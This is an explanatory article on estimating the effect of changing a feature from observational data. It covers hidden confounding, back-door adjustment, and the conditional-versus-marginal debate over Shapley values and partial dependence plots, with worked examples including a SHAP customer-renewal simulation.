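# Estimating the Effect of Changing a Feature from Observational Data, Without a Causal Graph and With Possible Hidden Confounding

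## Why is setting a feature different from observing it?

Causal inference is the study of what would happen if someone took an action, often using data in which nobody took that action. Such data are called observational, and they include hospital records, loan files and sales logs, which list cases as they arose. In machine learning, a model's inputs are called features, and what it predicts is called the outcome. An explanation of the model describes how the features affect the prediction, but people readily take it as advice about how to act. If a hospital's risk model gives lower scores to patients on a certain drug, a reader may conclude that prescribing the drug would lower the risk.

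Treating an observed association as the effect of changing a feature confuses two quantities. The observational quantity, E[Y | X = x], is the average outcome Y among cases where the feature X had the value x. The interventional quantity, E[Y | do(X = x)], is the average outcome if someone set X to x in every case, regardless of the value it would otherwise have had.

Setting a feature can even have the opposite effect from the one the observed data suggest. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps these patients and harms everybody else. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, nobody else does, and doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. In the records, 74% of treated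 patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if nobody received it, 40% would. The records are accurate, but about three quarters of the treated patients are resistant, compared with a quarter of the population, so the recorded survival rates reflect who got the drug as well as what the drug does.

Resistance is a confounder in this example, meaning a common cause of the feature (here, treatment) and the outcome. It affects treatment through blood pressure, and it is a hidden confounder if nobody records it. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) gives an everyday example of confounding in a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and they are also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol.

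### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Defining "setting" precisely requires a description of how the data were generated, such as a structural causal model. This model consists of observed variables, unobserved background variables, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one equation for each observed variable. Each equation is an assignment, so Y = f(X, U) means that X and the background variable U determine the value of Y. Rearranging the equation to solve for X would not show that Y determines X.

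Each model has a causal graph, with an arrow from every variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. A two-headed arrow between two variables marks a hidden common cause.

In *Causal inference in statistics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) defines the do-operator, do(X = x), as replacing the model's equation for X with the constant x and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow into X. The interventional distribution of Y is its distribution in the altered model. Observing X = x, by contrast, leaves all the equations in place and selects the cases where X came out as x. Those cases may differ from the others in ways that also affect Y.

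Suppose someone rolls two dice and writes down their sum and their difference. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who sees a sum of 2 knows the difference is 0, since both dice must show 1. But if the person sets the sum to 2 by misreporting it, the dice don't change, so the chance of a zero difference stays at one in six.

The definition makes two assumptions that matter for features in real datasets. The first is that the other equations stay the same when someone intervenes. Wang and colleagues point out that a treatment can change how patients behave or report their outcomes, which changes the equation for Y. The second is that "setting X" describes a definite action. They give the effect of obesity on heart disease as an example where this assumption fails. Diet, surgery and illness all lower body weight but presumably affect the heart differently, so there is no single answer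 to what would happen if a person's weight were lower.

An interventional quantity is also an average over a population, rather than the effect on one person. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip. You call heads and lose. Calling tails instead of heads has no effect on average winnings, but on that flip it would have made you $10,000 richer. Asking what would have happened on that flip is a counterfactual question. Answering such questions generally requires stronger assumptions, because even a randomised experiment never shows the same person under both choices.

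### Two models, one table

Take a feature X and an outcome Y that are both binary, and suppose the data settle into these proportions:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Among cases with X = 1, Y is 1 in 90% of them. Among cases with X = 0, the figure is 10%.

In model A, X is a fair coin flip, and Y takes the value of X with probability 0.9 and the opposite value otherwise. X causes Y, and there is no confounder.

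In model B, the fair coin is a hidden variable U. X always equals U. Y equals U with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. X does not appear in the equation for Y.

Both models produce the table exactly. In each, X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the other three cells follow in the same way. If we set X to 1 in model A, the average of Y is 0.9, because Y still copies X. If we do the same in model B, X no longer depends on U, but Y still copies U, which is 1 half the time, so the average of Y is 0.5.

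| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average Y among cases with X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average Y among cases with X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average Y if X is set to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average Y if X is set to 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of X on Y | 0.8 | 0 |

A million more cases would make the estimates of 0.45 and 0.05 more precise but wouldn't help us tell world A from world B. Causal uncertainty differs from ordinary statistical uncertainty in this way. Pearl observes that the effect of a bad assumption about a statistical parameter tends to disappear as the sample grows, while a bad causal assumption does as much damage in a huge sample as in a small one. Accurate prediction doesn't help us tell the worlds apart either. A classifier that guesses Y from X is right 90% of the time in both worlds, but in world B its accuracy falls to 50% once somebody starts setting X.

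A causal quantity Q is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same observational distribution also agree on Q. Pearl (2012) writes this in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* as P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂). If we assume only that some structural causal model produced the table, models A and B both qualify but disagree on the effect of X, so the effect is not identifiable. The table only narrows it to between −0.1 and 0.9. If we also assume that X and Y have no common cause and that Y does not cause X, model B is ruled out and every remaining model gives an effect of 0.8, even though the data have not changed.

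Bareinboim and colleagues prove that every structural causal model has a counterpart, as A has B, with the same observational distribution but different interventional distributions. When the observed variables depend on each other at all, the counterpart can be built essentially as model B was, by making every observed variable depend only on a hidden variable. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) contains the same result, that the observational distribution never determines all the interventional distributions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on this result to examine how far beyond the observed data one must go to settle disagreements between such models.

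A feature may also be a cause of an outcome even when the two show no association. Bareinboim and colleagues describe records in which treatment and recovery are statistically independent. One model that fits these records gives the treatment no effect. In another, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4, but the patients whom the treatment would help never receive it, so the benefit doesn't appear in the data.

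### Adjusting for a measured confounder

Things look better when the confounder is in the dataset. The usual remedy is adjustment: compare cases within groups that share the same value of the confounder, then average over the groups. With a measured confounder Z, the back-door adjustment formula is

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z).

The plain observational average has almost the same form:

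E[Y | X = x] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X = x).

The observational average and the adjusted average differ only in how they weight each group. The first uses how common the group is among cases with X = x, and the second uses how common it is in the whole population.

Here is a third model, C, which also reproduces the table above. Z is a fair coin, this time a recorded one, and X copies Z with probability 0.9. Y depends on both. In 2,000 cases, the expected counts are:

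| Z | X | Cases | Cases with Y = 1 | Average Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 900 | 855 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 900 | 45 | 0.05 |

Ignoring Z, the average of Y where X = 1 is (855 + 45)/1,000 = 0.9, and where X = 0 it is 0.1, as before. That is a difference of 0.8. Adjusting for Z, whose two groups are equally common, gives

E[Y | do(X = 1)] = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.70

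E[Y | do(X = 0)] = 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.30

and an effect of 0.4. Half of the raw difference came from X and half from Z.

The calculation is valid on two conditions. The first is that the analyst has measured enough of the confounders that, within each group, the only remaining link between X and Y is the effect of X on Y. Statisticians call this "no unmeasured confounding" or "ignorability". The analyst doesn't have to measure every confounder. In the drug example, nobody measures resistance, but it influences treatment only through blood pressure, which doctors do measure. Adjusting the survival figures for blood pressure therefore recovers 25% and 40% exactly.

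The second condition is positivity, which requires every value of X to occur in every group. Otherwise the formula includes an average over cases that do not exist. In Model B, X always equals U, so even if U were recorded, each group defined by U would contain only one value of X, and we could not compare X = 0 with X = 1 within either group. Model A would generate the same three columns if it included a recorded coin that fixes X and does nothing else, so even a complete record of the confounder would not distinguish the two models. A regression program with a few other variables would still print a number, but that number would come from the shape of the fitted curve, not from any observed comparison.

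Of the two conditions, only positivity can be checked from the data, at least in principle, by counting the cases. Pearl states that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, and that an analyst has to make some causal judgement before adjusting for anything.

### What a causal graph supplies

A causal graph records that judgement. Its most practical use is to sort variables into those an analyst should adjust for and those to leave alone. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives the rule for this, called the back-door criterion. A set of variables Z is sufficient for adjustment if it contains no descendant of X (nothing that X affects, directly or through other variables) and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. These "back-door" paths can create an association between X and Y even when X has no effect on Y. Adjusting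 for a variable in the middle of a chain or for a common cause blocks the path through it.

Adjusting for every measured variable can give the wrong effect, and we can't decide from the data alone whether to adjust for a variable. Suppose we add to the running example a measured variable M that agrees with X 90% of the time and always equals Y. M could be a common cause of X and Y, where X copies M with probability 0.9, Y always copies M, and X has no effect on Y. M could instead be a mediator, a step on the way from cause to effect, where M copies X with probability 0.9, Y always copies M, and the effect of X on Y is 0.8. Both cases produce identical data on X, M and Y, and positivity holds in both. Among records with the same M, Y doesn't vary with X, so adjusting for M gives an effect of 0. This is correct if M is a common cause, but wrong by 0.8 if M is a mediator.

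Adjusting for a common effect of two variables can also mislead, because it creates an association between them. For example, two fair coin flips are independent, but if a truthful witness reports that at least one coin landed tails, then learning that the first landed heads means the second must have landed tails. Wang and colleagues show that adjusting for even a distant consequence of the feature can create such an association. Adjusting only for variables that precede X doesn't prevent the problem, since such a variable can be the common effect of two hidden causes, one acting on X and one on Y.

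Older textbook rules treated roughly anything associated with both X and Y as a confounder, but a mediator also meets that criterion. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999) used graphs to show further shortcomings of the traditional criteria in studies with several potential confounders, and showed how to correct them.

Graphs can also rescue cases where no set of measured variables satisfies the back-door criterion. For these, Pearl gave three rules, the do-calculus, for rewriting an expression that contains interventions:

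- An analyst may add or drop an observation if, with the interventions in place, it carries no further information about the outcome.
- An analyst may exchange an intervention on a variable for an observation of it if no back-door path from that variable to the outcome remains open.
- An analyst may add or drop an intervention if it has no influence on the outcome, given everything else in the expression.

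If repeated use of the rules removes every do, the result is a formula in observational quantities, and the effect is identifiable. Pearl's example is smoking and lung cancer, with a hidden gene that promotes both. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene does not affect tar directly, the rules give a formula for the effect of smoking that uses only data on smoking, tar and cancer, so the gene need not be measured. In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules were enough. Two teams (Huang and Valtorta, and Shpitser and Pearl) proved in 2006 that they are. If the rules cannot remove every do, the graph alone does not identify the effect, though extra assumptions, such as a linear relation between the variables, sometimes can.

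All of this depends on the missing arrows. An arrow from X to Y allows for a direct effect, which may be zero, while leaving the arrow out assumes there is none. The smoking example relies on two such assumptions, that smoking has no direct effect on cancer and that the gene has no direct effect on tar. Pearl concedes that observational studies usually cannot test these assumptions, so somebody has to know they are true or be willing to defend them.

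Without a graph, an analyst has no basis for choosing which variables to adjust for, or for interpreting the adjusted number as an effect. When hidden confounders cannot be ruled out, the cautious graph has an arrow from X to Y and a two-headed arrow between them that represents a hidden common cause. Pearl calls this a bow pattern. It covers both model A and model B, and the do-calculus cannot identify the effect from it, because the hidden cause might account for any part of the association between X and Y. Measuring other variables does not help as long as the bow remains. The hidden cause would have to be strong to explain the whole association, as U is in model B, but nothing in the graph or the table limits its strength.

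## When an explanation leaves out a feature, should it condition or intervene?

The bow pattern blocks a causal answer when the outcome is something in the world, such as survival or employment. Explanations of machine-learning models usually concern the model's output instead. Anyone who can run the model can change an input and see how the output changes, so hidden confounding need not be a problem. Whether it becomes one in the most popular explanation methods depends on what they substitute for the features they leave out.

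### Shapley values and the two value functions

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. The usual way to compute one comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players, and the same rule can divide a prediction among features. Imagine that the features join one at a time, and that the expected output moves with each arrival. The feature that has just joined gets credit for the move. Since the credit depends on the order of arrival, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

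φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. The value function v(S) is the expected output when the explanation keeps only the features in S. With two features, the formula shrinks to

φ_1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})].

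Under this rule, the attributions add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one, features that contribute equally get equal credit, and a feature that never changes v gets none. It is the only rule that has these attractive properties and also satisfies a condition on how to combine two games. But the properties take v as given and don't determine how to get it from a model. A model with ten inputs cannot run on only three, so the other seven still need values.

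There are two common ways to fill in values for the left-out features. Here, x is the case to explain, x_S is its values on the kept features, and X_rest is the other features.

- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

If the data is laid out as a spreadsheet, the conditional version averages the model's predictions over the rows that match the case on the kept features. The marginal version replaces the kept features in every row with the case's values, then averages the model's predictions.

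Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, but because that is hard to compute, their code approximated it with the marginal expectation by assuming that the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two value functions agree in general only when the features are independent.

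Real features are rarely independent, so other researchers tried to estimate the conditional expectation more accurately. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, objected that the marginal expectation, which had been used as an approximation, was the right quantity, and that the attempted improvements made SHAP worse. Much of the literature now calls the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Their argument is about whether "interventional" is an accurate name for the marginal version.

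### An unused feature that gets credit

Janzing and colleagues begin with a simple example in which two binary features are always equal, and each is 1 with probability 1/2. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores the second feature.

| Features kept | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | x1 | x1 |
| x2 only | x2 | 1/2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

The columns differ only in the row where we keep x2 alone. If we condition on x2, we also learn x1, since the two are equal, and the expected output becomes x2. If we instead set x2 and draw x1 from its own distribution, we learn nothing about x1, and the expected output stays at 1/2.

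The conditional Shapley value of the unused feature is therefore

φ_2 = ½ (x2 − ½) + ½ (x1 − x1) = x1/2 − 1/4,

which is 1/4 when both features are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0. The feature that the model does use gets exactly the same number. With the marginal version, φ_2 = ½ (½ − ½) + ½ (x1 − x1) = 0, and x1 gets all the credit, x1 − 1/2.

This is consistent with the rule that a useless player gets nothing, because x2 changes the conditional v even though it never changes f.

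Perfect correlation isn't necessary for the effect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the formula for a linear model β1·X1 + β2·X2 whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional attribution for the first feature is

φ_1 = β1·x1 + (ρ/2)(β2·x1 − β1·x2).

If the model ignores X1, so that β1 = 0, X1 still receives a conditional attribution of ρ·β2·x1/2. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people. A linear model was trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but without body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal attribution of zero but a nonzero conditional attribution, which reduced the importance assigned to the other features.

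Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, α_j(x_j − E[X_j]). One set of experiments, with 1,000 runs, used correlated Gaussian features with random coefficients, first with three features (one with a coefficient of zero) and then with ten (three with zero). Another used 10,299 rows of smartphone sensor readings from people going about daily activities. Each of 1,000 runs picked four sensor features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and explained its prediction for a random row. The marginal values were closer to the true contributions than the conditional values were, and in the Gaussian runs they were most precise for the features with zero coefficients.

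These experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value equals α_j(x_j − E[X_j]) exactly, as Lundberg and Lee had already derived, so the marginal estimates could differ from it only through sampling error. The experiments show how far conditional values stray from the coefficients when features are correlated, but establishing that an explanation should report the coefficients requires the causal argument.

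### Setting an input is not setting a feature

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real feature, such as an applicant's income, from the input, which is the number someone types into the program. The two normally have the same value because the real income determines the typed number. But someone can type a different number without changing the applicant's income or the other entries on the form.

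So the causal graph of the program has a simple shape. Real features may influence one another and may share hidden causes. Each real feature has an arrow to its own input, every input has an arrow to the output, and there are no arrows between inputs. Setting the inputs in S removes the arrows that come into them from the real features. The remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, including the correlations among themselves. Hence

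E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function.

The result is a case of back-door adjustment. A hidden cause can link an input to the output only through the other inputs, because the function receives nothing else. All of the other inputs are in the data, so adjusting for them closes every back-door path. Hidden common causes of the features therefore don't bias the estimate, however strong they are, and we don't need to know whether income affects savings or the reverse. The statistician Qingyuan Zhao makes the same point in a 2024 talk, *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”*. He distinguishes "explaining a machine" from "explaining the real world" and notes that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds automatically for the machine.

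Rozenfeld interprets the conditional version causally. In the two-feature formula, ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] is the credit feature 1 would deserve if it caused feature 2, and ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})] is the credit it would deserve if feature 2 caused feature 1. The conditional Shapley value therefore averages over two causal assumptions that cannot both be true, and both are false if the features are correlated only because they share a hidden cause. He concludes that conditioning treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it when features are correlated. That seems right for anyone who wants to know how the inputs affect the output, but less clearly right for someone who only wants to know what can be inferred about the output from a feature, since a conditional expectation is not a causal claim.

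### Partial dependence plots

The marginal value function is older than SHAP. In 2001 Jerome Friedman proposed the partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction when a chosen feature is set to each of its values in turn and the other features keep their recorded values. The height of the curve is E[f(x_S, X_rest)], the marginal value function.

Zhao and Hastie (2019) noticed in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that the formula for partial dependence is also the formula for back-door adjustment. If the model has learned the true average outcome, so that f(x) = E[Y | X = x], then averaging f over the other features gives the adjusted average, with all the other features serving as the measured confounder Z. A partial dependence plot always correctly shows how changing the feature affects the program's average output, and it may also estimate an effect in the world.

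They require three things for the second reading. The model must predict well enough to stand in for the true average outcome. Somebody must know enough about the causal structure to say that the other features satisfy the back-door criterion. There must also be a suitable plot, such as the partial dependence plot or its variant that draws a separate curve for each case.

Zhao and Hastie's example of house prices in 506 areas around Boston shows how much the conclusion depends on causal knowledge. They wanted to estimate the effect of air pollution on price. They assumed that pollution causes none of the other recorded variables, such as crime or distance to the centre, and that those variables block every back-door path. With three different machine-learning models, the estimated price hardly changed until pollution passed a threshold, where the price dropped. They leave open whether pollution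 or unrecorded confounders explain the drop.

In data on cars, acceleration correlates strongly with fuel economy, but the partial dependence plots show little effect when the other variables are held fixed. The assumptions are plausible here because acceleration results from the car's design. They fail for the country of manufacture, which influences everything else about the car. American cars in the data had more than twice the average engine displacement of Japanese or European ones. Changing the country while holding the engine fixed leaves out the country's effect through the engine, so the plot can show at most a direct effect.

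Zhao and Hastie warn that these plots should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. They observe that people who collect data for prediction usually neglect to check the back-door condition.

### Inputs that could not exist

The drawback of the marginal version is that overwriting some columns and leaving the others alone produces rows that nobody has ever seen. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished school before they were born. It criticizes SHAP and partial dependence for this, as well as older methods that shuffle a column. The model never trained on such rows, so its output there may be close to arbitrary, yet the marginal average includes it. Even the zero in the two-feature example relies on f(0, 1) and f(1, 0), the model's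 outputs for combinations with probability zero.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often this produces wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite bit. A standard outlier detector found the outliers with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation of an outlier would give the five largest attributions to the first five features. With marginal Shapley values, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values failed because splicing the readings of one point with those of another creates rows whose features disagree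 with each other, and the detector flags those rows as outliers.

The same weakness lets someone hide what a model does. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal attribution for sex fell to zero in the second network, while the conditional attributions stayed similar. A network can recover information about sex from other features, and an auditor who looked only at marginal attributions would miss this.

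Rozenfeld replies that these are practical problems, which come from sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, and that people can often remedy them at least in part, but he regards the conditional version as flawed in principle. His reply is only partly convincing, because the marginal value accurately reflects how the program behaves on impossible inputs, but few readers of an explanation want to know that.

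Two of the three authors of the 2019 paper later accepted the problem. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, proposed a value function that sets the kept inputs as before but averages only over results that fall in a plausible region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

A second model, trained to recognise plausible inputs, can supply Z. This compromise works when the features are correlated loosely enough for mismatched values to remain plausible, but not when they are perfectly correlated. In the two-feature example, the plausible region contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so setting x2 to 1 and discarding the impossible row leaves x1 = 1. The unused feature's attribution then returns to 1/4.

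"Return x1" and "return x2" give the same output on every plausible input, so any explanation based only on plausible inputs must treat them alike. Frye and colleagues note that conditional Shapley values are identical for any two models that agree on the data, and they count this as an advantage. Anyone explaining a model has to decide whether to describe the function as written, including its behaviour where no data exist, or only its behaviour on cases that occur.

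Most recent work tries to measure or limit the damage. Borgonovo and colleagues convert the features to a Gaussian scale, predict each one from the others, and shuffle only the part that the prediction doesn't explain. They prove that the altered rows follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula, a standard model of dependence, describes the features. The method measures only the information that a feature does not share with the rest. *RelShap* (2026) handles features that determine other features, as a full address determines a postcode, by restricting the background data to valid combinations. In its linear example, X1 determines X2, and half of the credit that the marginal version gives X2 moves to X1.

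Extrapolation seems to be a worse problem on some datasets than others. *TRIP* (2025) introduces a statistical test for whether shuffling a feature pushes the model far enough from its data to bias the importance score. On gene-expression data from prostate cancer, the test flagged three of the summary features and passed the others. Simulations in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) are more reassuring. Across many model types, the shuffling score of an irrelevant feature shrank towards zero as the sample grew, with slight exceptions for two types at very high correlations. That is, well-trained models tended not to rely on features that carried no extra information. The paper still recommends conditional sampling for real datasets, which are finite.

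Software packages still differ in which value function they use. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, a fast version for tree-based models, default to the marginal value function. The package *shapr* (2025) specialises in conditional values, and its developers say that capturing feature dependence is crucial for a correct explanation.

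### When the question is about the data

Some people who ask for an explanation do not care about the model. Chen and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original SHAP paper, argue that the choice between conditioning and intervening depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they illustrate each with an experiment.

In the first, they trained a model on peer-to-peer loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then went down each ranking, changing up to ten features to the population average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional values gave credit to features that the model barely used, and changing those did nothing to the score.

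For their second experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that keeps a few features and drops the rest, and ranked the genes. This time the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did. When several genes carry similar information, a lasso may keep the wrong one, and conditioning shares the credit with the right one. They also show that the marginal ranking can serve this purpose if the model is an elastic net, a linear model that already shares the credit by spreading weight among correlated features.

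Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs. They then trained 1,024 more models, one for every subset of the ten features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These gains matched the original model's conditional values. So for a model that predicts well, conditional values indicate how informative each feature is about the outcome, and a feature can be informative without being a cause.

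Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, blur that distinction in an otherwise helpful example. They place the model f(x1, x2) = x1 in two settings. In a court, x1 is a criminal record, x2 is race, and the output predicts reoffending. The defendant should learn that the program ignores race, and the marginal version shows this. In a hospital, x1 is a high heart rate, x2 is obesity, and the output predicts a heart attack. They argue that obesity deserves some credit here, because losing weight could lower the heart rate. But conditioning would give obesity the same credit even if a hidden cause produced both the obesity and the high heart rate, and losing weight had no effect on heart rate.

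Their remedy is to split each conditional value into two parts, one from setting the input and one from the input's dependence on other features. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, all of x1/2 − 1/4 falls into the dependence part. A reader can then see that the program ignores the feature and that the feature is still informative, but not why it is informative.

It is unclear how much any of this helps the people who receive explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight kinds of Shapley explanation, including marginal and conditional ones, to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, but explanations consistently made people more confident. The version participants found clearest draws every missing feature independently,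 and so ignores all correlations. Sarpong and Commey ask that anyone who publishes an attribution state which value function produced it.

### Where the causal argument stops

The case for the marginal version holds when the outcome is the output of a program whose inputs someone sets one by one, but it fails when the outcome is something in the world. A classifier trained on the table of X and Y from the previous section, which both model A and model B produce, predicts 0.9 when X is 1 and 0.1 when X is 0. For a case with X = 1, the marginal Shapley value of X is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. This correctly describes the classifier under both models, yet the effect of X on Y is 0.8 in model A and zero in model B. The hidden cause U is decisive for the effect of X on Y, though it doesn't matter for explaining the classifier.

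It also fails when changing one real feature changes others, even if the only outcome of interest is the model's score. Someone who takes a better-paid job will soon report different savings too, and the form includes both income and savings. Zhao gives an example in which each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance and the model returns X2. The features are statistically independent, so both the marginal and conditional versions give X1 zero. Now suppose X2 is generated by multiplying X1 by a separate random sign. Changing the real X1 then flips X2, and therefore the output, in every case. Taufiq and colleagues explain that causal Shapley values include these indirect effects by intervening on the real features, which requires knowing the causal relations among them.

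The last exception concerns explanations in terms of concepts that are not inputs. An image model takes in pixels, but a person may want to know whether snow in the picture affected the answer. Pictures with snow also differ in their light and in the animals they show, and these differences reach the model through other pixels. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding between features and predictions, which is safe for pixels, therefore fails for higher-level features like snow.

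## What goes wrong when an attribution is used to decide what to change?

People regularly use attributions to answer questions about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME, another popular explanation method. Of the 150 that used either method to explain a model, 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. One paper treated its SHAP values as evidence of what satisfies hotel guests and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. Sarpong and Commey list similar claims from published papers, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution.

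An attribution can have the opposite sign from the feature's effect, even its effect on the model's own prediction. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. If the coefficient is 2 and the feature is one unit below average, the attribution is −2, although raising the feature by one unit would raise the prediction by 2. This is partly why, in simulations by Ragodos and colleagues, SHAP often gave the wrong sign for a feature's relationship with the outcome, even when the true relationship was linear and the features were independent. Dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from its average helps, but the causal errors remain.

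### A simulation with known answers

SHAP's own documentation includes a detailed example of these errors, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues. They simulated 10,000 customers whose subscriptions were up for renewal. The data have eight features: discount, ad spending, monthly usage, time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, interactions with the customer, and the regional economy. How much the customer needs the product and how many bugs they ran into also affect renewal, but are missing from the data.

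They trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict renewal, and explained its predictions with SHAP. Because they had written the simulator, they could also compute the true effects by fixing a feature at some value, rerunning the simulation and averaging the renewals, which implements the do-operator in code.

| Feature | Effect SHAP suggests | True effect | Source of the error |
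|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Raises renewal | Raises renewal | None |
| Bugs reported | Raises renewal | None | Hidden confounding |
| Discount | Lowers renewal | Raises it slightly | Hidden confounding |
| Ad spending | Raises renewal | None | Measured confounding |
| Sales calls | Raises renewal a little | Raises it more | Another feature absorbs the effect |

Discount, ad spending and bugs reported had the three largest attributions. A manager who acted on them would cut discounts and buy more advertising, and neither would help. SHAP's attribution for the economy matched its true effect because nothing else in the simulation influences the economy and it isn't correlated with the other causes of renewal.

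### Hidden confounding can reverse the sign

Customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter more bugs. They also report a larger share of those bugs and are more likely to renew. In the simulator's equation for renewal, each bug a customer encounters lowers a renewal score by 0.0025, and reporting a bug has no effect. One unit of product need, about one standard deviation, raises the score by 0.18. Product need is not one of the model's inputs, so the model uses bug reports as a proxy for it.

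The same thing happens with discounts, in the opposite direction. The simulated sales staff give larger discounts to customers who need the product less. The largest possible discount, 50%, adds only 0.025 to the score, about a seventh of what one unit of product need adds, so the association between discounts and low need hides the benefit.

A linear model shows how large such an error can be. Suppose

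Y = bX + gU + e

X = dU + h

where U is a hidden confounder, e and h are noise, and U, e and h are independent. The effect of X on Y is b. An analyst who has only X and Y fits a straight line, whose slope is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Substituting the equation for Y gives

Cov(X, Y) = b·Var(X) + g·Cov(X, U) + Cov(X, e).

The last term is zero because e is independent of X, and Cov(X, U) = d·Var(U). Dividing by Var(X) gives

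slope = b + g·d·Var(U)/Var(X).

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It is a product, so it is zero if U has no effect on X or no effect on Y.

Suppose X is the discount, Y is renewal and U is product need, with b = 0.5, g = 3 and d = −1, and U, e and h each have variance 1. Then Var(X) = 1 + 1 = 2, and the slope is 0.5 − 3/2 = −1.0. Raising the discount by one unit raises renewal by 0.5, but the fitted line falls by 1.0. The attribution also has the wrong sign, because it is this slope times the discount's distance from its average.

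The wrong slope, −1.0, also predicts better than the true effect, 0.5. Its mean squared error is 5.5, compared with 10 for the true effect and 7.5 for ignoring X. Training a model to predict accurately therefore moves its slope away from the true effect.

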